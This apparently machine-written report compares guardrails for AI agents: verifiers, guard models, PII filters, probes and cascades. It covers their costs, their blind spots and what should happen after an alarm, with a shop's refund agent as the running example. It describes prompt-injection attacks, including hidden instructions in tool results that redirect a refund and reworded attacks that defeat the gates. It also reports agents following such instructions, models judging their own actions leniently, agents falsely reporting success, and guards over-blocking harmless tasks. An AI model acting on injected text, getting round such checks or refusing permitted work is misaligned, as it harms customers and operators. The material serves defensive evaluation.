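
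### How the amount of text affects the price

Checks that reread the whole conversation become more expensive as it grows. If each step adds L tokens and a guard reads the full history at every one of n steps, it reads

L(1 + 2 + … + n) = L·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. For five steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 15,000 tokens, while a filter that reads each new piece once processes 5,000. At 20 steps, the totals are 210,000 and 20,000. A shop comparing hosted services that charge by the amount of text should therefore estimate how often each service will read the same words, as well as compare the listed prices.

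A PII filter that runs on the shop's own computers costs very little per message. Yashwant and colleagues' fastest design with a name recognizer handles about 74 resumes a second on one processor core, so a million texts of that length would take less than four hours. Presidio handles about 27 a second and would take a little over ten hours. Using patterns alone would take less than four minutes. AgentRedGuard can process about 50 tool results a second on one core in batches of 32, although a live agent would rarely have 32 results waiting at once.

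### Six guardrails on one test bed

A fairer comparison of designs comes from robotics. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails attached to the same agent, which used GPT-4o to plan household jobs in a 3D simulator. Each guardrail was timed on 300 harmless tasks.

The table shows how long each guardrail itself took, and the total time relative to the same agent without a guardrail. A ratio of 2 means a task took twice as long. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard each ran in four versions, which checked either the instruction or the plan, with or without a camera image.

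| Guardrail | How it decides | Own time per task | Total time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a trained guard model | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to each scene | 7.59 s | 2.77 |
| MADRA | Several language model agents debate | 9.72 s | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 4.45 |

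Wang and colleagues class AgentSpec, RoboGuard and RoboSafe as rule-based, yet their delays range from almost nothing to nearly 23 seconds. How often a guardrail calls a large language model predicts its delay much better than whether it has rules. Delays measured on software agents follow the same order, with fixed patterns fastest, small trained models next and general language models slowest.

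The total time ratio can make an overcautious guardrail look fast, because a wrongly blocked task ends early. This is how one version of EMBGuard could have a ratio below 1. RoboSafe wrongly stopped 91% of the harmless tasks and still had the highest ratio, because it examined each action and sometimes made the agent plan again.

How early a guardrail runs also affects how much work the agent wastes on a harmful request. Llama Guard stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded agent's running time when it checked only the instruction text, and after 30% to 88% when it ran only after the plan was complete. The shop could likewise save time by screening requests for abuse before the agent looks up orders, but it would still need the check on the refund.

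The simulator's tasks and camera images are very different from customer service, so the times in seconds won't apply there, but the large gaps between designs probably will.

### Running the agent twice

Some defenses use the agent itself as the check. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether a tool call comes from the user's request or from instructions hidden in a tool result. Suppose an order's delivery notes tell the shop's agent to refund a stranger's card. AttriGuard would handle the resulting call like this:

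1. It holds the proposed `issue_refund` call.
2. It rewrites the order record to weaken anything that works as an instruction, while keeping the facts. It makes several versions, from lightly to heavily rewritten.
3. It runs the agent's current step again with the rewritten records. The earlier steps stay as they were, so that a different plan can't cause a different result.
4. It compares the new calls with the original by meaning, since a model may phrase the same call in two ways.
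5. If the refund to the stranger's card disappears when the notes lose their force, AttriGuard blocks the call.

AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent, according to He and colleagues. CaMeL, an earlier defense that plans the agent's work before reading any outside data, uses about five times as many. AttriGuard can run its tests in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

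If the extra tokens cost the same on average as the original ones, AttriGuard would roughly double the shop's model bill. PolicyGuard raised the model bill by 7% to 21% in the airline test. Doubling the bill is a high price for a shop whose main problem is honest customers asking for the wrong kind of refund, but it could be worthwhile for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can transfer large sums.

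### Reading the agent's own activations

NeuroFilter reads the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The agent computes them anyway, so NeuroFilter needs no second model or second run, and the only extra work is interpreting them.

In the simplest form of this technique, a developer collects activations from acceptable and unacceptable examples and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. For a list of activations h, the probe calculates

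score = w·h + b

where w holds one learned weight for each activation and b is a constant. The application flags the text if the score is above a threshold. With 4,096 activations, this takes about 4,096 multiplications. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need billions for every token it reads or writes.

To use a probe, a developer needs access to the model's internals, which usually means running an open-weight model on the company's own machines. He et al. point out that proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 don't let outsiders inspect their activations, so a company whose agent runs on one of them couldn't add a probe itself. The developer also needs labeled examples, and has to train a new probe after switching models, because the same activation value can mean something different in the new model. A verifier that reads ordinary text can stay in place when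 the agent's model changes.

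## Which failures does each design miss?

Suppose the shop ignores cost and runs a verifier, a guard model and a PII filter on everything its agent does. The guard model checks only for a standard list of harms, and the PII filter looks for names, addresses, email addresses and card numbers.

### Six events in the shop

1. The agent refunds $80 to the original card without checking the customer's identity, which the shop's policy requires.
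2. The agent insults a customer who has complained twice.
3. The agent emails Dana a receipt that contains the full card number.
4. The agent asks the courier to collect the boots from Dana at "Northgate Oncology Clinic", although the street address would be enough.
5. `get_order` returns a delivery note with hidden instructions to refund a stranger's card.
6. The agent makes two refunds of $50 each on an $80 order.

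The verdicts in this table are reasoning from how each design works, not measurements.

| Event | Verifier | Guard model | PII filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without identity check | Catches it, because a required step is missing from the conversation | Misses it, because a refund fits no harm category | Misses it, because a proper refund contains the same data |
| Abusive reply | Catches it if the policy covers tone | Catches it, because abuse is a standard category | Misses it, because an insult needs no personal data |
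| Card number in an email | Catches it if the policy bans full card numbers | Uncertain, because some guards have a privacy category but the card belongs to the recipient | Catches it, because card numbers have a known format and a checksum |
| Diagnosis implied by a clinic's name | Catches it if the policy limits what couriers receive | Probably misses it, because nothing in the text sounds harmful | Probably misses it, because the text names no illness |
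| Hidden instructions in a tool result | Uncertain, because it may notice the note or follow it | Probably misses it, unless its training included injected tool results | Misses it, because instructions are not personal data |
| Two refunds of $50 | Catches it if it adds up earlier refunds | Misses it, because both calls look ordinary | Misses it, because both calls contain ordinary refund data |

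The verifier could catch the most events, but four of its six verdicts depend on what the shop has written down or asked the verifier to add up. A refund policy would probably cover identity but not clinics. Real verifiers also check less than this one. PolicyGuard checks only mutating calls, so it would not examine the abusive reply or the delivery note. No design catches an action that isn't passed to it.

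A name recognizer might mask "Northgate Oncology Clinic" as an organization, but it would mask a shoe factory's name the same way because it doesn't distinguish sensitive places from other organizations. ToolMinimize uses a list of sensitive places, which helps only if the clinic is on the list.

To catch the two refunds, the verifier needs to know about the first when it checks the second. If the customer returned a week later and started a new conversation, each refund would be below the $80 price and could pass. The shop could prevent this more reliably by having `issue_refund` keep a running total for each order.

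### Harmful words and wrong actions

The guard model does poorly in the table because it is built to detect harmful content, and a tool call can be unsafe without containing any. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) give an example in which a user asks an agent to review an invoice, but the agent pays it instead, with the correct vendor and amount. No message in the record is harmful, but the user never authorized a payment.

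One study tested three guard models on matched pairs of agent records, one safe and one unsafe, and measured how often each guard gave the unsafe record the higher score. In the harmful-content pairs, both records had the same scenario and tools, but one contained harmful content. All three guards scored the unsafe record higher in more than 70% of these pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. They did no better than chance on the tool-use pairs, where the messages and final action were identical and the only difference was that the unsafe record left information out of the description of the tool that the agent called.

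A simple readout of the guards' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. The activation pattern for unsafe tool use was almost unrelated to the one for harmful content, so making a guard more sensitive to abusive language is unlikely to help it recognize a wrong refund.

Jiao and Anderson used this finding to build TACIT, which classifies agent records from a model's activations. With a basic probe, it averaged 80.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records. But when they left the benchmark being tested out of training, the probe scored 62.6 and the best guard 61.1. Most of the probe's advantage therefore depended on training with examples from the same benchmark.

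Zheng and colleagues compare the designs more directly. They ran a general model, content guards and their own agent guard, StepGuard, on the same calls from Mou and colleagues' TS-Bench. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and number of calls.

| Model | Injected instructions: unsafe calls caught | Injected instructions: safe calls flagged | Harmful requests: unsafe calls caught | Harmful requests: safe calls flagged |
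|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 8% | 100% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16% | 4% | 82% | 17% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0% | 0% | 67% | 7% |
| StepGuard 4B | 99% | 6% | 79% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 caught nearly everything in both sets, but it flagged about 130 of 206 safe calls in the harmful-request set. It had no company policy to apply, so its false alarms don't reliably predict how often a verifier with the shop's policy would block a proper refund.

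*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, also found that general models were consistently better than specialized guardrails at judging tool calls. It compared 13 general models with 7 specialized guardrails on more than 1,000 agent records covering 12 kinds of risk, including injected instructions, privacy leaks and invented details.

The guards' results correlated strongly (0.79) with their scores on tests of handling structured data, such as JSON, a common format for tool calls. The results had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. A guard may therefore miss a bad call partly because it reads structured data poorly.

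### Hidden instructions in tool results

Specialized training can help a lot when the danger is narrow. In June 2026, Dingeto and Leeney tested five detectors on tool results from four business services, including Slack and Salesforce. Of these results, 133 contained injected instructions and 110 were harmless. Their own detector, AgentRedGuard, had not been trained on any of the four services.

| Detector | Parameters | Main purpose | Injected results caught | Harmless results flagged |
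|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Harmful content | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Jailbreaks | 2 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 22 million | Prompt injection | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| ProtectAI | 184 million | Prompt injection | 13 of 133 | 15 of 110 |
| AgentRedGuard | 142 million | Injected tool results | 132 of 133 | 0 of 110 |

PromptGuard 2 and ProtectAI are designed to detect prompt injection, but they did almost as badly as the content guards. ProtectAI flagged 14% of the harmless results but only 10% of the injected ones. None of the four general-purpose detectors was trained on injected tool results, and the attacks in this test were subtler than explicit commands to ignore the user.

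AgentRedGuard raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. A shop whose tools return 1,000 harmless results a day might see up to 27 false alarms daily. In a separate set of 404 harmless, model-generated results, AgentRedGuard flagged one.

The 99% recall is probably too optimistic for attacks from other sources. Dingeto and Leeney built both the test and the detector, and the same two Claude models wrote the attacks for training and testing. AgentRedGuard caught 85.5% of 269 injected results written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of 90 written by Gemini 3 Flash. Detectors in general do worse against attackers who adapt to them than on a fixed set of examples.

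AgentRedGuard reads the tool result without the user's request, so it can't check whether an instruction in that result matches what the user wanted. Dingeto and Leeney added the request to the input, and the new version appeared to make no mistakes. But when they paired harmless results with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of those results. It had learned to recognize which requests came from the attack data. Training that removed this shortcut produced a detector that made no use of the request.

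Mozilla.ai tested a wider range of open detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an undated post written in or after June 2025. The attacks came from the BIPIA dataset, with 11,250 in emails and 22,550 in tables. The harmless examples were 11,248 prompts from WildGuardMix. The table includes four of the ten detectors to show how much the results varied. Its last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

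| Detector | Email attacks caught | Table attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | About 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | About 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | About 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | About 25% |

Mozilla.ai recommends PIGuard, which had an F1 of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables. However, a detector that stopped a quarter of harmless tool results would make the shop's agent almost unusable. The rate of false alarms in a shop could be higher or lower than in the test, because the test's harmless examples were chat prompts, not emails and tables. Detection can also depend heavily on the format of the text. Sentinel misses nearly every attack in a table, and a shop that tested it only on emails would not find this out.

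### Faulty function calls

A small model trained to judge text may not be able to verify tool calls. Mozilla.ai tested two such judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 examples from HammerBench, a dataset of correct and faulty function calls. The judges had to decide whether the function existed, suited the request and had enough parameters. FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38.

Adding three worked examples to FlowJudge's prompt raised its F1 to 0.50, but its verdicts were inconsistent. Agreement between pairs of runs was only 0.26 or 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One correct call scored 1 out of 2, then 2, then 1 across three runs. In the first run, FlowJudge wrote that the call met all three criteria but deducted a point for a missing detail. Neither judge was designed for this task, and PolicyGuard's results with GPT 5.4-mini suggest that a more capable model with a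 checklist does much better. A shop should still run a verifier several times on the same calls before trusting it with refunds.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model can also score well on public tests and still be weak in its own specialty. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. The test covered only users' prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the guards would check agents' replies or tool calls.

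Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the public prompts was only 56.2%.

The published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the new set's larger share of harmful prompts doesn't explain the drop. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, or it may rely on openly harmful wording, which was less common in the new prompts.

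Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one new prompt is labeled as one the guards should refuse, but it only asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). Many honest people would ask that. The drop is too large for a few such labels to explain, but 33.8% may understate how often Qwen3Guard made a sensible decision.

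### Harm spread over several calls

Cartagena and Teixeira describe an agent that looks up a list of patients and then queries a medication database. Neither lookup is forbidden, but together they can reveal who takes which drug. The rules in their study checked each call separately, so they could not detect the combination.

AgentSpec checks individual calls against hand-written rules. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec also missed attacks that split a harmful task into permitted steps, because each call satisfied the rules.

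One remedy is to record earlier calls and check them for dangerous sequences. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a tracker with seven such sequences, including data theft and data destruction. For instance, it can raise an alarm when an agent reads a file of passwords, encodes the contents and then sends data to an outside address. The tracker detects only sequences that someone has listed in advance, so it would miss the two $50 refunds unless the shop added a rule for them.

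A model that reads the whole record could detect harmful combinations of calls that nobody listed. Long records don't necessarily make this harder, since detection in *TraceSafe* improved at later steps, when the models had more of the agent's behavior as input. But the record has to include all the calls involved, and harm that builds up across several conversations or agents may not appear in any one record.

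### When the verifier repeats the agent's mistake

A second model adds little protection if it misreads the policy in the same cases as the agent. Let a be the share of requests the agent misjudges, b the share the verifier misjudges, and r the correlation between their errors. The share that both misjudge is

both wrong = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose the agent misjudges 5% of refund requests and the verifier misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5 requests in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 25 in 1,000. The verifier's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but with correlated errors it misses about half of the agent's 50 mistakes instead of a tenth.

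Language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base model. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, so a stronger verifier may make fewer errors than a weak one, but the errors it does make may be more like the agent's.

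Choosing a different kind of model may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with two classifiers that choose among fixed answers without writing text. The models graded essays, chat replies and other writing that people had already graded. When one classifier, Jev, was wrong with high confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

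Some of this agreement may come from a shared grading standard. Most of the models graded more harshly than people did, so they could all be counted wrong on the same debatable essay. A refund policy is less open to interpretation, so the models' errors could overlap less in a shop.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when six language models judged whether agents had chosen the right tools, parameters and order for a task. On hard requests where the judges had no reference answer, all six scored about 77% to 82% for agreement with a program that knew the correct calls, for four of the five agents tested. The score gives partial credit, and a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the program's would get about 50%. For calls written by GPT-5.4, combining all six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge.

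The judges' scores were so similar partly because their instructions were to give full marks by default. But changing the default raised scores by 1 point or less for the three strongest agents. Letting one judge reason before its verdict changed its score by at most 0.3 points.

A verifier that shares the agent's model can still be useful, as PolicyGuard's main test showed, but it matters how the developer presents the call to it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

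In one test, models rated their own code patches. When they did so in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. The chance fell to 89% when a model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In another test, models that had followed an injected instruction were five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it appeared as their own output.

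Merely telling a model that it had written the action did not cause this leniency, and more time to reason did not consistently reduce it. The effect was also much weaker for actions written by other models or people. A shop that tests its verifier on a fixed set of other agents' calls could therefore overestimate how well the verifier will judge calls from the shop's own agent. PolicyGuard's code should avoid much of the problem because it builds a new prompt for each check, whereas asking the agent in the same conversation whether it is sure about a refund would not.

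### Text that misleads the check

A check that reads untrusted text can be misled by the same words that mislead the agent. A planted "pre-approved" note, like the one in PolicyGuard's tests, would still be in the verifier's prompt even if the verifier came from a different developer.

Guard models can also answer a prompt instead of classifying it. In Young's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to block. An application that looks only for the word "unsafe" might treat such an answer as approval.

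Small classifiers such as AgentRedGuard and PIGuard output only a label or a score, so their input can't make them write anything else, but unusual wording can still lead them to the wrong label. Code that compares the card in the refund call with the card in the order record doesn't read delivery notes, but it works only if customers can't edit the card field.

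## How should the checks be combined, and what should happen after an alarm?

None of the three designs reliably catches all six events in the shop, so a team will probably run several checks. The team can let any one of them block a call, which catches more bad calls but accumulates the false alarms from every check. Or it can require a second check to confirm an alarm from the first, which removes most false alarms but still lets through any bad call the first check missed.

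### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose check 1 has recall R₁ and false-positive rate F₁, check 2 has R₂ and F₂, and their errors are independent. If either check may block a call, the combined rates are

recall = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂).

If both must agree before a block, the rates are R₁R₂ and F₁F₂.

The next table applies these formulas to 100,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. Check 1 has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and check 2 has 80% and 2%.

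| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Check 2 alone | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Either may block | 98 | 2,977 | 3% |
| Both must agree | 72 | 20 | 78% |

Only about 8 in 100 of check 1's alarms are correct, because harmful calls are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for false citations, reports the same problem and concludes that checking with a language model is useful mainly where bad items are common or where people filter the alarms afterwards.

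Real checks often make the same mistakes, as an agent and its verifier do. If check 2 repeated 30% of check 1's false alarms instead of 2%, about 300 false alarms would remain, and only 19% of the alarms raised by both checks would be correct.

False alarms also build up over a task. If we again assume independent errors, and each of n checks has a false-positive rate F, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. The AgentDojo tasks in the StepGuard test had 4.22 calls on average. At a 1% rate, one check on every call would interrupt about 4% of harmless tasks, and three checks on every call would interrupt about 12%. In practice, a guard that misreads one rule will tend to flag the same kind of task repeatedly, so fewer tasks may be interrupted, but some of them several times.

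### Requiring confirmation in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured results for a check whose decisions to block must be confirmed. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its permission prompts. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run unchecked. For other actions, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model judges the same text again, this time reasoning before it decides.

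| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real dangerous calls missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on real dangerous calls. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, correct alarms would rise from 1% to 17% of all alarms. The test had only 52 real dangerous calls, so the full system's true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

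In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A refund verifier could make the same mistake if a customer wrote "please sort this out" but never confirmed the $80.

### When is a cascade a poor bargain?

A cascade runs a cheap check on every call and sends only some calls to an expensive one. If the cheap check takes t₁ seconds, the expensive one takes t₂, and a share α of calls goes on to the expensive check, the average time is

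t₁ + α·t₂.

If a 39 ms classifier sends 5% of calls to a 7.9-second verifier, the average delay per call is 0.039 + 0.05 × 7.9, or about 0.43 seconds. The delay is 39 ms for most calls but about eight seconds for one in twenty.

The 5% assumption is optimistic. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed patterns settled 74.2% of an agent's steps and a language model judged the other 25.8%. At that rate, the average in the example would be 2.1 seconds. The share sent to the model hardly changed when the proportion of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%, because it depended mostly on how complicated the harmless work was.

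A cascade saves time only if t₁ < (1 − α)t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the times taken by the first and second checks and α is the share of calls passed to the second. *Parallax* (2026) reports a median time of 1.9 seconds for its classifier and 2.1 seconds for the language model behind it. The classifier would have to settle more than 93% of calls by itself to save any time. *Parallax* attributes the classifier's slowness to start-up overhead in the software, which better engineering could reduce.

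A slower check may also catch fewer errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to detect agents that wrongly report success. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a small classifier caught 72% of the false reports in about a millisecond, while the strongest language model judge caught 13% and took about four seconds. Requiring that judge to confirm each of the classifier's alarms would probably have discarded many correct alarms.

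For the shop's refunds, the main problem with a cascade, where a cheap check decides which cases the verifier reads, is that the cheap check may be unable to detect the error. AgentRedGuard, the 39 ms classifier, looks for injected instructions. It would have no basis for flagging the honest customer's refund to a new card, so nearly all such refunds could go through unverified. Skipping the verifier would save at most about a cent per conversation, far less than the $80 lost to a mistaken refund. A cascade makes more sense for replies, where a small guard model can pass routine messages and send doubtful ones to a larger model.

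### ChannelGuard's gates and verifier

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested fast gates together with a language model verifier. The system has a planner, three workers that use tools and memory, and a model that combines the workers' answers. Gates check the text at six points where it passes between parts.

Each gate compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. It converts the sentences and phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. If the similarity is 0.60 or above, the gate blocks the text. If it is between 0.42 and 0.60, the gate keeps only the first two sentences. A gate takes about 5 ms.

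Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rates the safety of each surviving worker's answer five times. In the main text of *ChannelGuard*, a low average is enough to reject an answer, but the pseudocode also requires the five ratings to disagree.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without and with the gates, in 30 runs each.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's message | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
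| Instruction in a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Reworded instruction in the user's message | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

The gates blocked all 30 poisoned tool results with each of five agent models, but those attacks rarely worked even without the gates. On direct instructions, the gates produced a statistically significant improvement for the two small models but not for GPT-5. Rewording the instruction defeated the gates almost completely.

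The verifier ran in both conditions, so the improvements came only from the gates. It used 31% of all tokens with GPT-5 and about 61% to 62% with the small models, yet it missed more than half of the reworded attacks. This is partly because its prompt tells it to judge how safe a text is without supplying a policy or the user's request, and the attacks only tried to make the system print a harmless marker. A team can therefore use most of its tokens on a check that is poorly matched to the attacks. A verifier given the shop's policy would have more information to judge by, so we can infer little from these results about how it would perform.

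Disagreement among the ratings was a useful warning that the system did not use. In the GPT-5 runs, 354 sets of ratings had a safe average but varied widely, and 69 of them came from runs in which the attack succeeded. Rejecting all 354 would have caught those 69 but also rejected 285 others.

Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack. Without the gates, no attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 90 runs with poisoned tools or memory, but the cloud provider's filter stopped the attack in 54 of those runs. A team that saw only the final score could switch providers and lose that protection without knowing it. The shop should therefore log which check stopped each call and, if it can, test its own checks with the provider's filter off.

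The newest models may resist nearly all attacks without extra checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that outside testers made 720 attempts to hijack its latest models with hidden instructions. None succeeded with auto mode on, and the average success rate was only 0.09% with it off. Those attacks were too weak to show how much the extra checks would help against a better attacker.

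### Stop, edit or explain

After an alarm, the runtime can stop the task, remove the offending text and continue, send the agent a remediation, or ask a person.

Mou and colleagues compared two responses to an alarm from their guard, TS-Guard. One ended the task, and the other gave the agent the guard's analysis and let it choose another action. The table shows results on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
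|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| | Stop | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| | Feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| | Stop | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| | Feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

With GPT-4o, feedback doubled the share of tasks completed compared with stopping, and let through hardly any more attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the stopping arrangement used Meta's LlamaFirewall, which also filters the agent's input. The benefit of feedback also depends on the quality of the guard. When Mou and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback from two other guards, it completed fewer tasks than with no guard.

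The content of the feedback matters too. In another set of injected attacks, 26% succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B when it received only a safety rating, compared with 7% when it received the full analysis. Similarly, in PolicyGuard's results, a specific remediation led to fewer wasted turns than ToolGuard's fixed error message.

Removing text works well when the filter can identify exactly what to remove, such as a card number in a reply. Cutting text by position is much riskier. When ChannelGuard shortened suspicious user messages during attacks, only 41% to 77% of them led to a safe result, depending on the model. The attack was often in the first two sentences, which ChannelGuard kept.

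Remediation is weaker when the customer is dishonest, because the agent may repeat the reason for a block and the customer can then change their story. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who do this. In one retail scenario, a customer wants a refund sent to an outside email address as a new gift card, without the approval the policy requires. Two defenses reduced failures by only about 8% to 9% on average across the benchmark. The failures include cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request but then also refused the permitted one.

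Agents also failed more often when the customer began with an unrelated honest request, so a shop shouldn't relax its checks just because a conversation has gone well so far. After an alarm, the message to the agent should name the next permitted step, such as offering the gift card on the account. It should leave out details that would help someone get around the rule, such as the amount above which staff review a refund.

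### Execute, ask or refuse

Safety Sentry, the 4-billion-parameter guard from Chen and colleagues, has a separate verdict for calls that may be fine but need a person's confirmation. It gives a probability to each of three decisions: execute (E), ask (A) and refuse (R). If "refuse" is the most likely, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = E / (E + A)

and executes the call if q is at least a threshold τ. If q is lower, it asks.

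Suppose a call gets 0.60 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.10 for refuse, so q is 0.67. The guard asks if the threshold τ is 0.68, Chen and colleagues' general setting. It executes the call if τ is 0.38, which gave the best balance for a ticketing service. The best value for a password manager was 0.78. An operator can change τ without retraining the guard, but no value of τ overrides a refusal.

Safety Sentry chose the right decision for 91.0% of test steps. It asked needlessly about 5.1% of the steps it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time, but it had no training on the labeling scheme. On an email service that Safety Sentry had never seen, the gap narrowed to 85.4% against 80.8%, and Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%.

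Even a 5.1% false-alarm rate is high when the guard checks every step. With about 5.5 steps per case, as in the timing test, roughly a quarter of harmless cases would include at least one needless question if the errors were independent.

People also become careless when they see too many permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

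Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. But users appear to pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. A shop will probably get better decisions from staff if it asks them rarely and shows them the amount, the card and the rule in question.

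Questions about consent should go to the customer, and questions about exceptions should go to staff. A customer can confirm the $80 but can't authorize an exception to the shop's own rule, and would always say yes to a refund on the new card.

### When the guard itself fails

A guard can crash, time out, or return something that is not a verdict. The system then either stops the action (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Kang and colleagues suggest adding fail-closed handling to PolicyGuard where a deployment needs it.

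Timeouts may be the most common failure. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a language model judge averaged 15.3 seconds per check, but 5% of its checks took longer than 28 seconds. The 99th percentile was exactly 180 seconds, so some checks probably hit a time limit. A program that checked formal rules finished 99% of its checks within 2.3 ms.

If the shop allowed a judge like this 30 seconds and then failed open, it could leave almost one refund in twenty unchecked. A dishonest customer might also be able to force a timeout by pasting in pages of text. Failing closed would delay the same refunds until staff could review them, which is annoying but reversible.

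When a guard is down, whether the agent can still act should depend on whether the shop can undo the action. The shop can't easily recover a refund or an email, so the checks on those actions should fail closed, which means blocking the action. A label on a support ticket is easy to change, so the agent can keep adding labels. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it lets Claude Code edit project files without a check, because version control can restore them.

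Code should also treat any guard model output other than a clear approval as a failure, since some of these models answer a prompt instead of classifying it.

After a failure, the runtime has to retry the check without repeating the action, so each refund needs a fixed identifier that the payment service will accept only once. If a refund waits an hour for staff, code should look up the order again before paying, in case another agent has already refunded it.

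### Personal data in the guard's logs

A verifier that reads the whole conversation receives everything the customer wrote, including Dana's knee operation. Kang and colleagues point out that the agent's privacy protections must therefore cover the verifier and its logs. They also prompt the verifier to use actual values from the conversation in its remediations, so even a short message about a block may contain personal data.

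A PII filter that records every match can leave the shop with a riskier log, because the log then lists card numbers and addresses already sorted by type.

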